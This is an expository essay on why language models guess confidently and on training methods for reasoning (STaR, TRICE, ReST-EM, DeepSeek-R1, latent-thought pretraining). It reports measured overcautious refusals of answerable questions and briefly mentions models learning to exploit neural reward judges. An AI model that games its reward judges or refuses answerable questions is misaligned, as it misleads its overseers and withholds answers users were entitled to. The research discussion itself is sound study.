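A guess can also distort whatever the model writes next. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who has been told where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from recordings of the expert, which leave out what the expert was told. In these recordings, the prize is always in the box the expert opens.

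Now the model has to choose. It has no information, so it picks a box at random. It then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, because that was always true when the expert opened a box. The expert's choice was evidence about where the prize was, but the model's own choice isn't. The correct calculation treats the model's choice a as an intervention, written do(a):

P(prize | a) = 1, but P(prize | do(a)) = 1/2.

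Ortega and colleagues call the mistake self-delusion. They simulated five slot machines and an expert who chose the best one 60% of the time. An imitator that took its own past choices as evidence tended to repeat them, and in two of the three runs they show, it mostly played a worse machine. An imitator that learned only from the payouts favored the best machine by the end of all three runs.

Something similar can happen in text. In the ten-answer example, people who stated an answer had looked it up, so what they wrote next agreed with it. Once the model has picked an answer at random, it predicts what a well-informed writer would add, and may supply details or invented reasons to support that answer. According to Ortega and colleagues, the effect is small when the rest of the text shows what the writer knew, for example because the user has pasted in the relevant page. It can be large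 when the text is ambiguous.

As a remedy, Ortega and colleagues propose having an expert show the model what to do after the model's own choices, including the bad ones. Published text can't provide this because it records only what the expert did. They make a convincing case that the mechanism exists, but their small simulations can't show how many of a real language model's errors it causes.

### Teaching a model facts it doesn't have

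In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when fine-tuning data includes facts that a model lacks. They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and short factual questions, such as where a place is or who founded an organization. To check which facts the model already had, they asked it each question after ten different sets of worked examples and collected 17 answers per set. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was right, which happened for 36% of the questions. They sorted the known facts into three groups by how reliably the model got them right.

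They then fine-tuned copies of the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on new questions peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples but only a few of the unknown ones. At that point the unknown examples had done almost no harm, and leaving them out made little difference. The harm came later, as the model learned them. Across all the runs, accuracy on new questions, in percent, roughly followed the formula

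accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U,

where K is the fraction of the training set made up of known facts that the model had learned to answer, and U is the same for unknown facts. If unknown facts that the model had learned made up a tenth of the training set, accuracy was about 0.8 percentage points lower.

A model can learn new facts from training on answers it doesn't know, but it can become much worse at recalling facts it already knew. Gekhman and colleagues trained one copy of a model only on unknown facts, then tested it on questions the original model had answered reliably. When training stopped at the best point, the copy still got 95.6% of them right, but after 50 passes through the training data it got only 55.8%. A copy trained only on reliably known facts got 98.4% after 50 passes.

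Gekhman and colleagues also replaced the answers to unknown facts with "I don't know", in a dataset where half the facts were unknown. The model then learned to decline 41% of the test questions, including many it would have got wrong and some it would have got right. Wrong answers fell from 57% of all test questions to about 22%, and right answers fell from 43% to about 36%.

### Forgetting or bluffing?

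The harm spread to types of questions that weren't in the training data. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned a habit of answering without knowledge. But much of the drop in accuracy was on facts the model had known before, which it could have forgotten.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) compared the two explanations in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They first reproduced the effect on open models. When a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters learned 8,000 unknown facts along with 8,000 known ones, its accuracy on other known facts fell by about 15 percentage points. Without the unknown facts, its accuracy stayed stable.

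They then taught the model which countries some invented places were in. Some had names made from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random labels, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The model knew nothing about either kind, so if practice at answering without knowledge caused the harm, both should have lowered accuracy on known facts by similar amounts. With a million invented places, the realistic names lowered it by 39 points and the random labels by at most four. With 10,000 places, the loss grew steadily as the labels became more like real names.

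Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts interfere with similar ones already in the model. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also makes the model more likely to place Milan in Greece. They prevented most of this interference by penalizing the model when its output probabilities moved away from those of an earlier copy of itself. The 15-point loss shrank to about two points, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts.

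This is strong evidence that forgetting accounts for most of the errors in these experiments, but it doesn't refute the mismatch argument. Kaplan and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination only if the model used to get that question right, so they didn't measure whether training made it more likely to guess about facts it had never learned. Random labels also look nothing like ordinary names, so a habit of guessing about them might not carry over to questions about real places.

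### Answers that people actually wrote

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, measured how often the mismatch occurs in real training data. They used 3,467 answers from Open Assistant, a collection of conversations written by members of the public. Another AI model split each answer into separate claims, about 18 on average, and wrote five questions for each claim that required knowledge. Qwen3-4B-Base, the model to be trained, answered each question twice. The researchers counted a claim as known if at least two of its questions got an answer that agreed with it and at most two got one that contradicted it. 20.6% of these claims failed the test, so training on the original answers would have taught the model to make about one in five of them without being able to recall them reliably.

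Becker and colleagues removed the unknown claims and had the other model rewrite each answer without them. In 302 cases too little was left, so the answer became a refusal. They trained one copy of Qwen on the original answers and another on the rewritten ones, then asked both for biographies of 500 people. An automatic fact-checker rated 36.0% of the first copy's claims as supported, compared with 56.2% of the second's. In descriptions of 500 subjects that were more varied, the shares were 76.6% and 84.2%.

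Much of this improvement came from caution. The second copy refused to write 252 of the 500 biographies, while the first refused four. The second copy made roughly 2,000 false claims instead of 9,000, but also only half as many true ones.

The refusals in the rewritten data could have caused all of this on their own. Becker and colleagues therefore trained three more copies on data with the same 302 refusals and the same number of other answers, 1,777. The only intended difference was how many of the knowledge-dependent claims in those other answers the model already knew:

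| Share of claims already known | Biography claims supported | Biographies refused, of 500 | Claims about varied subjects supported | Varied subjects refused, of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51.8% | 214 | 84.7% | 97 |
| 50% | 39.5% | 13 | 78.7% | 45 |
| 0% | 39.1% | 4 | 79.0% | 22 |

All three copies of the model were trained on the same number of refusals, but only the one whose other training answers stayed within its knowledge refused often. This is the best evidence here for the mismatch argument, because it measures willingness to guess and forgetting doesn't obviously explain it. But it comes from one model and one dataset, and the answers with more unknown claims were also shorter. The effect also wasn't gradual, since raising the share of known claims from none to half hardly improved accuracy.

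A model that refuses more unanswerable questions may also refuse more answerable ones. In a test with questions about invented concepts, the copy trained on rewritten answers refused 66.3% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 43.9% for the copy trained on the originals. But only 71.4% of its refusals were on unanswerable questions, compared with 79.0% for the other copy.

Becker and colleagues tried an existing method that trains a model on its own answers, a seemingly easier way to keep it within its knowledge. The fact-checker found support for only 34.0% of the claims in the resulting biographies, slightly fewer than after training on the human-written answers. The model's own answers already contained guesses, so training on them reinforced the guessing.

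### Guessing before and after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on human answers can't be the only cause of confident errors. Kalai et al. (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pretraining leads to false statements even if every sentence in the training text is true. Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern, so a model that hasn't learned someone's birthday can't tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones. Kalai et al. prove that for facts like these, a model's error rate after pretraining should be at least about as high as the share of the facts that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong.

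The proof assumes that the model's probabilities are accurate on average, which pretraining encourages. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would predict text very badly. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) had proved a simpler version that did not include questions or "I don't know" answers.

The birthday argument resembles the ten-answer example, with 365 answers instead of ten. It mostly extends the mismatch argument, because pretraining text also consists largely of statements by people who knew something the model doesn't. But it means that cleaning up the fine-tuning data can't prevent all guessing, since the model has already learned to guess before fine-tuning starts.

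Kalai and colleagues also blame the way developers test models. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine grade answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". In the ten-answer example, a guess earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Reinforcement learning with that scoring would reward guessing, so Goldberg's remedy works only if wrong answers are penalized.

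Kalai and colleagues suggest telling the model to answer only if it is more than a stated fraction t confident, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. With t = 1/2, a wrong answer loses one point, so a random guess among ten answers scores 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 on average, and "I don't know" becomes the better choice.

Later training can reduce guessing. Becker and colleagues also tested public versions of OLMo 3 7B, an open model, from successive stages of its training. The fact-checker supported 30.7% of the model's biography claims after supervised fine-tuning, 45.7% after training on comparisons between better and worse answers, and 51.8% after reinforcement learning. Refusals rose across the same stages, from nine to 200 and then 229.

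### A missing fact or a missing calculation

If a model has never seen someone's birthday, it can't work the date out by reasoning, so it should look it up or admit that it doesn't know. A missing calculation is different, because the question contains everything the model needs to work out the answer. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", telling it to give only the number if it knew. It answered two or three in all ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled out the word letter by letter and correctly counted one.

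Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for pretraining to cause errors on systematic facts such as arithmetic. These errors need another explanation, such as a method the model never learned or a calculation with too many steps to complete in one pass. Some calculations, such as decrypting a message without the key, are too hard even when the model writes out the steps, so "I don't know" is again the right answer.

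Readers can't see either kind of gap in a finished answer. Someone who spent several minutes on a long multiplication states the product as flatly as someone who looked up a birthday states the date. When Deng and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small on products without the working, every response in the training data was written this way.

The fine-tuning experiments deal almost entirely with missing facts. Gekhman and colleagues used facts that nobody could work out from the question, as did Kaplan and colleagues. Becker and colleagues included some claims about procedures, but they kept every claim that relied on general reasoning without checking whether the model could do that reasoning. Training on bare answers to hard calculations plausibly also teaches a model to guess, but these experiments don't test that. To test it directly, researchers could train a model on answers it couldn't calculate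 in one pass, then check whether it became more likely to guess on new problems when it could also decline or write out its working.

The remedy would probably be different too. Becker and colleagues improved accuracy by deleting claims that the model couldn't recall. Deleting every answer that a model couldn't calculate immediately would remove the hardest problems from its training data. Adding the missing steps instead could teach the model to work out those answers.

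## How can a model write its own rationales when the answer is known?

Paying people to write the missing steps is expensive, and Ren and colleagues found that human-written solutions could even make a model worse. But a model that has read many worked solutions can usually write some kind of rationale itself. If someone has recorded the correct answer, a program can check whether the rationale reaches it.

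### Try, check and retrain

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR* (short for Self-Taught Reasoner), turned this idea into a loop. They started with a pretrained model, a large set of questions with answers but no reasoning, and about ten worked examples. Each round had five steps:

1. The model reads the worked examples and a question, then writes a rationale and an answer. It does this for every question in the set.
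2. A program compares each answer with the recorded one and keeps the rationales that led to a match.
3. The model tries the failed questions again, this time with the correct answer marked as a hint. The program keeps the new rationale if it ends in that answer.
4. The researchers remove the hints and fine-tune the original pretrained model on all the rationales they kept.
5. The newly trained model starts the next round, until accuracy stops improving.

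The third step is *rationalization*, in which the model sees the correct answer as a hint and writes a rationale for it. In one example, the question is where you put your grapes just before checking out, and the hint marks "grocery cart" as correct. The model writes that the answer should be where groceries go before checkout, and that a cart fits best. The researchers then remove the hint and train the model on the rationale as if it had found the answer unaided. Without rationalization, the loop eventually stalls because questions the model can't solve never enter its training data. The researchers restart training from the original model in every round to keep it from fitting its own earlier output too closely.

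The loop without hints is a rough form of reinforcement learning. Suppose an attempt earns a reward of 1 if its answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The total expected reward J is the sum, over all the questions, of the model's probability of answering correctly. Its gradient is

∇J = Σ_i E[ 1(ŷ_i = y_i) ∇ log p(ẑ_i, ŷ_i | x_i) ].

Here ẑ_i and ŷ_i are the rationale and answer that the model produces for question x_i, y_i is the correct answer, and E is an average over the model's possible attempts. The term 1(ŷ_i = y_i) equals 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so wrong attempts contribute nothing to the sum, just as STaR leaves them out of its training data. STaR simplifies this calculation by making only one attempt per question, choosing the most probable token at each step (*greedy* sampling), and by updating the model many times on the same batch of attempts.

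Zelikman and colleagues used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters that is now long out of date. They tested it on CommonsenseQA, which has everyday questions with five options each, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The scores, in percent, were:

| Method | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt, no training | 36.6 | 3.1 |
| Training on answers only | 60.0 | 5.8 |
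| STaR without rationalization | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| STaR with rationalization | 72.5 | 10.7 |

STaR beat answer-only training on CommonsenseQA and GSM8K, even though it ended up using only 87% and 29% of their training questions, respectively. GPT-3, a model about 30 times larger, scored 73.0% on CommonsenseQA after training on answers alone. As with Nye's scratchpads, though, part of STaR's advantage must come from writing before answering. Rationalization added little on GSM8K, where it supplied rationales for only 0.5% of the questions.

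Hints helped most at the start of an arithmetic experiment. Before training, GPT-J got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right, and after one round with hints it got 32%. It could then learn sums of several lengths at once, whereas without hints it mostly had to master each length before learning the next. After 16 rounds, STaR reached 89.5% on sums of up to five digits, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on 10,000 answers without rationales.

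Zelikman and colleagues also asked 20 crowdworkers to rank rationales for CommonsenseQA questions. The workers were 30% more likely to rank STaR's rationales above those GPT-J wrote before training than the reverse. They were also 74% more likely to prefer STaR's rationales to ones written by people, which came from an earlier crowdsourcing project. The researchers think this second result mainly reflects how hard it is to get good rationales from people, and they don't take it as a sign of human-level reasoning.

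The loop can't start unless the model already gets some questions right by reasoning. GPT-2 was too weak to start it even on arithmetic. On yes/no questions, bad rationales often pass the check, because a random guess is right half the time.

Zelikman and colleagues tested more random sampling as a simpler alternative to hints for solving hard questions. A setting called *temperature* controls how random a model's choices are. At zero, sampling is greedy, meaning the model always picks the most likely next token. Temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7 consistently led to worse models than greedy sampling without hints. More of the correct answers came from incorrect reasoning, and in arithmetic the written steps became nonsense.

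### Three ways to reach one answer

To see what greedy sampling misses and what a hint changes, suppose a model can approach a word problem by guessing an operation from the wording, drawing up a table or writing an equation.

| Rationale | Probability of choosing it | Chance it gives the right answer | Product | Probability given a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.2 |
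| Table | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| Equation | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.3 |

The products add up to 0.30, the model's overall chance of getting the answer right. This is the sum over z in the latent-variable formula, and statisticians call it the *marginal likelihood* of the answer. Dividing each product by 0.30 gives the last column, the *posterior* p(z | x, y), which is the probability of each rationale once the answer is known.

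If sampling is greedy, the model guesses every time, and its most probable answer is almost certainly wrong. STaR would then treat the question as unsolved, although about 30 of 100 random attempts would pass the check: 6 guesses, 15 tables and 9 equations. The three methods appear here in their posterior proportions, so sampling at random and keeping the correct attempts draws rationales from the posterior.

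Suppose training now makes the model choose among the three approaches in those proportions, and each approach works as often as before. The chance of a right answer then rises from 0.30 to 0.54, and another round raises it to about 0.69. The model learns to prefer tables and equations although nobody has labeled any approach as better.

An ideal hint would make the model draw from the posterior directly, so all 100 attempts would be usable instead of 30. In the worst case, a real model would pick an approach exactly as before and then write down the answer it was shown. All 100 attempts would then pass the check, but 60 of them would be guesses, compared with one in five of the rationales that passed without a hint.

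### Keeping one rationale for every question

*Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, by Phan, Hoffman and colleagues at Google, introduced TRICE, a method that targets the posterior more directly. It maximizes the average *logarithm* of the marginal likelihood, whereas STaR's J adds up the probabilities. The gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p, so a question the model gets right 1% of the time has 100 times as much weight in TRICE's gradient as in STaR's. Phan and colleagues argue that models trained with STaR tend to stop improving on the hardest questions because those questions contribute so little to J.

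For a single question, the gradient is

∇ log p(y | x) = Σ_z p(z | x, y) ∇ log p(z, y | x).

In the example, training should therefore make the table, the equation and the guess more likely with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With real text, there are too many possible rationales to list, so TRICE needs a way to sample from the posterior.

It does this by keeping one rationale for each question in a memory. Each time a question comes up in training, the current model attempts it again, and a correct attempt replaces the stored rationale. The model then trains on whichever rationale is stored, if it is correct. In the example, a new rationale would enter the memory about once every 3.3 attempts, and over time the memory would hold a guess 20% of the time, a table 50% and an equation 30%. This is a simple case of Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods for sampling from distributions that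 are hard to compute. It is only approximate here because the model keeps changing and a stored rationale can go out of date.

A question the model rarely solves still contributes to training through its stored rationale. STaR also stores rationales, but trains on the same ones for many updates. Phan and colleagues found that the model then memorized these rationales and reproduced them in the next round, so the loop stopped finding new ones.

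TRICE also reduces the random noise in each update. It takes the gradient for the stored rationale and subtracts β times the gradient for the fresh attempt, where β is the success rate on the other questions in the batch. The gradient for a random attempt is zero on average, so the subtraction doesn't bias the update. If β is 0.9 and the fresh attempt is correct, it becomes the stored rationale, and its gradient shrinks to a tenth. If the attempt is wrong, the stored rationale counts in full, and the update also makes the wrong attempt less likely. TRICE therefore learns from wrong attempts, which STaR discards, and the noise approaches zero as the model approaches perfect accuracy.

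Phan and colleagues compared several methods on GSM8K and on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 varied reasoning tasks. They used a mid-sized PaLM 2 model and trained only a set of numbers placed before each question, leaving the model's own parameters alone. Accuracy in percent was:

| Training | BIG-Bench Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 70.4 | 19.4 |
| Human-written rationales | not tested | 58.6 |
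| STaR | 62.0 | 53.5 |
| Random attempts, keeping the correct ones | 64.6 | 77.9 |
| TRICE without noise reduction | 67.8 | 72.8 |
| TRICE | 72.8 | 74.7 |

TRICE did much better than STaR on both. By the end of training, TRICE had found a correct rationale for 98.8% of the GSM8K training questions, compared with 80.2% for STaR. But sampling four attempts per question and keeping the correct ones did slightly better than TRICE on GSM8K. The memory may matter less when the model can already solve most questions within a few attempts. Answer-only training nearly matched TRICE on BIG-Bench Hard, where many tasks are multiple choice, but did very badly on word problems.

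On GSM8K, the model learned more from its own rationales than from human-written ones. Phan and colleagues suggest that the prediction loss puts more weight on how a person words an argument than on the argument itself. The model also overfitted so badly to the human rationales that they had to stop training early.

### What a hint does to the reasoning

Phan and colleagues got a result close to the worst case in the three-rationale example. In an alternative to TRICE, they trained a second set of parameters to make the model write rationales with the answer in view. The model learned to write the rationale it would have written without seeing the answer, then add the correct answer at the end. In one rationale, it calculated a loss of $10,000 on a house sale and then gave the answer as 70,000. Even in TRICE, filling the memory with hinted rationales at the start slowed training on GSM8K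 and gave worse results.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, isolated the effect of the hint. They had Qwen3-8B solve math problems once without help and once after being shown the answer and asked for reasoning that reaches it. They kept correct responses to the same 935 problems from both conditions, then trained one copy of the model on each set. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the copy trained on unaided reasoning scored 95.1%, almost the same as the original model, while the copy trained on hinted reasoning scored 78.9%. On harder AIME problems, they scored 71.7% and 44.4%, respectively.

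Both sets of rationales had passed the same check, so the check alone can't prevent this damage. Hinted rationales were shorter, but cutting the unaided ones to the same length did no harm. More importantly, 47% of the hinted rationales stated the answer in the first fifth of the text, compared with 27% of the unaided ones. A copy trained only on those early-answer rationales scored 64.2%. When Lee and colleagues deleted the line where the answer first appeared in each rationale and trained again, the score rose to 88.8%.

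Most of the harm came from asking the model to argue toward a known answer, rather than from showing it the answer. When the prompt showed the answer but told the model to derive the solution first, the trained copy scored 90.7%. Two neutral instructions gave 93.7% and 94.3%.

Filtering unaided attempts also makes the training data depend on the answer, and in the three-rationale example it gives exactly the posterior. But the model wrote each of those rationales without knowing the answer, so the text normally contains the steps that led to it. Like a published proof, a hinted rationale can leave out the search for the answer and still pass.

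STaR uses hints only for questions the model has failed, which does less damage than training entirely on hinted rationales. When Lee and colleagues added such rationales to the unaided ones, the MATH-500 score fell from 95.2% to 91.2% for Qwen3-8B and from 92.2% to 90.7% for a weaker model. The weaker model had scored 79.6% before any training, and training it entirely on hinted rationales raised that to 82.4%. Hinted rationales can therefore be better than no training but worse than unaided ones. This fits with GPT-J's gains, since GPT-J had far more to learn than Qwen3-8B. Lee and colleagues also found no clear harm on multiple-choice tests, and CommonsenseQA, where rationalization gave STaR an extra 3.7 points, is multiple choice.

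Hints can also make a model's training generalize less well. In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3.1 8B to judge which of two responses people would prefer, using recorded preferences as the known answers. A version trained on rationales written after seeing the preference did as well on similar comparisons as one that learned from its own unaided judgments, both right and wrong. But on a different benchmark, the version trained on hinted rationales did worse than the original model. Mahan and colleagues suspect, but didn't test, that the hinted rationales were too unlike what the model would write by itself, so it couldn't reproduce that kind of reasoning on unfamiliar comparisons. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps* (2026) reports that giving models the correct answer didn't consistently improve their reasoning.

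Rationalization is still used for questions a model can't otherwise solve. *SkillFactory* (2025) describes a prompt that gives Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the answer and tells the model to reason as if it had never seen that answer. The researchers then discard any response containing the word "hint". This removes open references to the hint, but a rationale that works backward from the answer without saying so would still get through.

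### Many attempts and no hints

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, dropped the hints and had the model make more attempts at each problem instead. In early experiments, they had found that rationalization produced many more solutions with correct answers but incorrect reasoning. Their method, ReST-EM, samples 32 solutions to each math problem, or 64 to each programming problem, at a temperature of 0.7. A program checks the math answers against the recorded ones and runs the code on test cases. The method keeps at most ten correct solutions per problem so that easy problems don't dominate, then retrains the original model and repeats the process.

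The "EM" stands for *expectation-maximization*, a standard method for learning when part of the data is missing. It alternates between estimating the missing part, here by sampling solutions and keeping the correct ones, and adjusting the model to make those solutions more likely. In the three-rationale example, two such rounds raised the success rate from 0.30 to 0.54 and then to 0.69.

Random sampling harmed GPT-J but worked for the PaLM 2 models that Singh and colleagues used. Phan and colleagues, who also sampled at random, suggest that their stronger model wrote better rationales from the start. If most correct answers come from sound reasoning, checking the answer lets through fewer unsound rationales.

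PaLM 2 models trained on their own solutions did better than models trained on human-written ones, partly because they had several solutions to each problem instead of one. To remove this advantage, Singh and colleagues took about 5,000 problems and used exactly one solution to each, written either by a person or by the model. The model-written solutions still gave better results. The researchers suggest that these solutions are closer to what the model would naturally write. But a smaller PaLM 2 model also learned more from a larger model's solutions than from human ones, so a solution doesn't have to be the model's own to be useful.

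Repeating the loop helped on math, but the gains soon leveled off. The larger model scored 41% on new math problems after two rounds and 41.9% after three. A single round with three times as many solutions reached only 40.3%, so some of the benefit came from sampling again with an improved model. On programming, which had only 2,342 training problems, the second round lowered the model's accuracy on new problems while its accuracy on the training problems kept rising.

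Keeping only correct attempts may also discard useful reasoning. *Hint Tuning* (2026) compares training on 1,000 rationales, right and wrong, with training on only the 421 correct ones. The model trained on the full set scored 50.0% on the 2025 AIME, and the one trained on the correct rationales scored 43.3%. According to the paper, this is because the filter mostly removed long explorations of hard problems. The evidence is weak because the full set was also more than twice as large, and the difference amounts to two of the exam's 30 problems.

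### Rewarding the answer and leaving the reasoning free

ReST-EM alternates between collecting a large batch of attempts and training on them. Reinforcement learning can instead use fresh attempts from the current model throughout training. The reward comes from a *verifier*, a program or reference answer used to mark an attempt right or wrong. The Chinese company DeepSeek described a large-scale version in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

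DeepSeek began with R1-Zero, which it trained directly from a pretrained model. For each question, the model wrote 16 attempts. An attempt earned one reward for a correct answer and another for putting its reasoning and answer between the right markers. The content of the reasoning had no effect on the reward. DeepSeek avoided using another neural network to judge the reasoning because it had found that models learn to exploit such judges.

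The training program then compares each attempt with the others on the same question. If r_i is the reward for attempt i, the attempt's weight in the update is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards).

Suppose all the attempts follow the format and only one is correct. That attempt gets a weight of nearly 4, and each wrong one gets about −0.25. If half are correct, each correct attempt gets 1 and each wrong one gets −1. Training makes attempts with positive weights more likely and those with negative weights less likely, so a correct attempt has more effect when correct attempts are rare. A penalty also keeps the model from moving too far from a recent copy of itself.

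If all 16 attempts fail, the model has no difference between them to learn from. The same limit led Zelikman and colleagues to add hints. When a model solves a question 1% of the time, all 16 attempts will fail about 85% of the time. DeepSeek used no hints and relied on a strong starting model and about 5.3 million attempts over the whole run.

R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses also became much longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. At one point in training, it suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often when reconsidering a step. DeepSeek had not given it examples of this behavior during reinforcement learning. The reward favored whatever led to more correct answers, which apparently included writing long responses and checking them.

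At this stage of training, people still supply the questions and reference answers, but the model no longer imitates human solutions. The reference answers serve only to mark its attempts. DeepSeek says it chose this method partly because human-written responses often leave out reflection and verification. A model rewarded only for results can find steps that people didn't write down, or steps that no person would have used. But it can train only on questions whose answers a program can check, so DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs.

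Reinforcement learning still starts from a model trained by imitation. R1-Zero began as DeepSeek-V3-Base, which was trained to predict 14.8 trillion tokens of text, including a lot of mathematics and code. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, this training enabled the model to produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Some web pages in the training text contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned partly from machine-written reasoning. Without such training, a model would, like GPT-2, produce almost no correct attempts to reward.

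DeepSeek brought back some direct imitation for R1, the version it built for users. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek collected R1-Zero's correct attempts, had people rewrite some of them in a conversational style, and used another model to rewrite thousands more. Fine-tuning on these before a round of reinforcement learning made the model much better at following instructions, but its AIME score was 59.0%, below R1-Zero's 77.9%. DeepSeek attributes the lower score to the small size of the rewritten dataset. More reinforcement learning, along with further fine-tuning on the model's own filtered attempts, brought the final R1 to 79.8%. R1's reasoning uses "I" more often than R1-Zero's because DeepSeek chose that style for the rewritten examples.

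## Can a model reconstruct the thoughts behind ordinary text?

STaR, TRICE and DeepSeek's reinforcement learning all need questions with recorded answers or tests that a program can apply. A lecture, a court opinion or a web page about statistics has no final answer to check. But a model can treat the text as the known result and write thoughts that might have led to it. Researchers then train a model on the text and the thoughts together.

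One document that Ruan and colleagues used is a web page about principal component analysis, a method of finding the directions in which data varies most. The page tells readers to subtract the mean from the data first but barely explains why. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, adds the reason in a thought placed before that passage: without this step, the computed variances would partly reflect the data's mean instead of its spread.

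### One network, two directions

Write X for a passage and Z for the thoughts behind it. The *joint model* gives the probability of both together:

p(Z, X) = p(Z) p(X | Z).

The joint probability of the thoughts Z and the passage X is the chance of having Z at that point in the document, multiplied by the chance of then writing X. The *inference model*, q(Z | X), takes the passage and estimates which thoughts came before it, which approximates the posterior over Z.

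Ruan and colleagues train a single network as both the joint model and the inference model. They cut each document into passages of about eight sentences and pair each passage with one thought. A coin flip decides which comes first. If the thought comes first, the network trains as the joint model, learning to produce the thought from the earlier text and then use it to predict the passage. If the passage comes first, the network trains as the inference model, learning to infer the thought from the passage. A marker at the start of each thought indicates the order. Both cases use the usual next-token loss, so the rest of the training program stays the same.

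The trained network can write a thought before answering a math question, much like a chain of thought. It can also read new web pages and write the thoughts behind them as data for its own further training.

### Thoughts from a stronger model

For their first test, Ruan and colleagues gave TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, further training on 480 million tokens of mathematical web text. GPT-4o-mini wrote the thoughts. Every method had a budget of 8 billion training tokens, which meant going over the same material several times. The scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, and on the easier GSM8K were, in percent:

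| Training text | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| The original pages, repeated about 16 times | 5.7 | 5.8 |
| 8 billion tokens of different pages, no repeats | 11.2 | 13.3 |
| Paraphrases in several styles | 11.1 | 12.4 |
| Paraphrases with step-by-step reasoning | 19.4 | 21.1 |
| The original pages with thoughts | 25.4 | 33.6 |
| The same thoughts, mixed with unrelated passages | 22.4 | 20.2 |

Adding the thoughts helped more than increasing the number of original pages 17-fold. But GPT-4o-mini has learned far more mathematics than TinyLlama, and the thoughts it generated contain definitions and derivations that the pages leave out. TinyLlama could learn mathematics from these thoughts even if they were unrelated to what the pages' writers were thinking. The rise from 5.7% to 25.4% therefore can't show that recovering a writer's thoughts helps.

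The paraphrases with reasoning partly control for the teacher's knowledge, because GPT-4o-mini wrote those too, and slightly more of them. Models trained on the thoughts still scored six points higher on MATH. But four paraphrases of a page repeat much of the same content, while the thoughts concentrate on what the page leaves out, so they may pass on more of what GPT-4o-mini knows. The comparison therefore doesn't fully separate the effect of the text's form from that of the teacher's knowledge.

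The last row of the table is a version that treated the thoughts as ordinary text and separated them from the passages they explained. It kept about 85% of the improvement over the repeated pages on MATH, but lost 13 points on GSM8K. Ruan and colleagues conclude that the gains come mainly from modeling thoughts and passages together, which fits the GSM8K result much better than the MATH result. Some of the advantage also depends on how the model reasons during the test. When they made the fully trained model write its reasoning as ordinary text, without the markers for thoughts, its MATH score fell to 20.3%.

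### Thoughts from the model itself

Ruan and colleagues also tested a loop called BoLT, short for Bootstrapping Latent Thoughts, in which the model writes its own thoughts:

1. TinyLlama first trains on 240 million tokens of web text with thoughts by GPT-4o-mini, to learn what thoughts look like.
2. The resulting model reads a separate collection of 1.92 billion tokens and writes four possible thoughts for each passage.
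3. The program gives each thought a weight and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights.
4. The researchers train the original TinyLlama on the passages and the chosen thoughts. The new model then writes better thoughts for the same passages, and the loop repeats.

The weight of a thought is

w = p(Z, X) / q(Z | X) = p(Z) p(X | Z) / q(Z | X).

A thought gets a high weight if it is plausible in advance and makes the passage likely. Dividing by q corrects for how readily the model proposes the thought, since one that comes up often already has more chances to be selected. The weight also partly guards against thoughts that merely copy the passage. A copy makes the passage almost certain, but it is about as improbable in advance as the passage itself, so the low p(Z) cancels the advantage.

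The earlier word problem shows how the selection works, with the right answer in place of the passage. The model could guess, make a table or write an equation, and the joint probabilities of each method and a right answer were 0.06, 0.15 and 0.09. Suppose q doesn't use the answer and proposes the three methods with their original probabilities, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The weights are then 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. If the four samples are two guesses, a table and an equation, the weights add up to 1.6, so the program picks the equation with probability 0.9/1.6, or 56%. Over many sets of four samples, it picks a guess about 31% of the time. It would pick a guess 60% of the time with only one sample, and 20% of the time, the posterior probability, with a very large number.

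More samples therefore bring the chosen thoughts closer to the posterior but require more computation. Ruan and colleagues tried one, two, four and eight samples in the first round, and each increase produced a better model.

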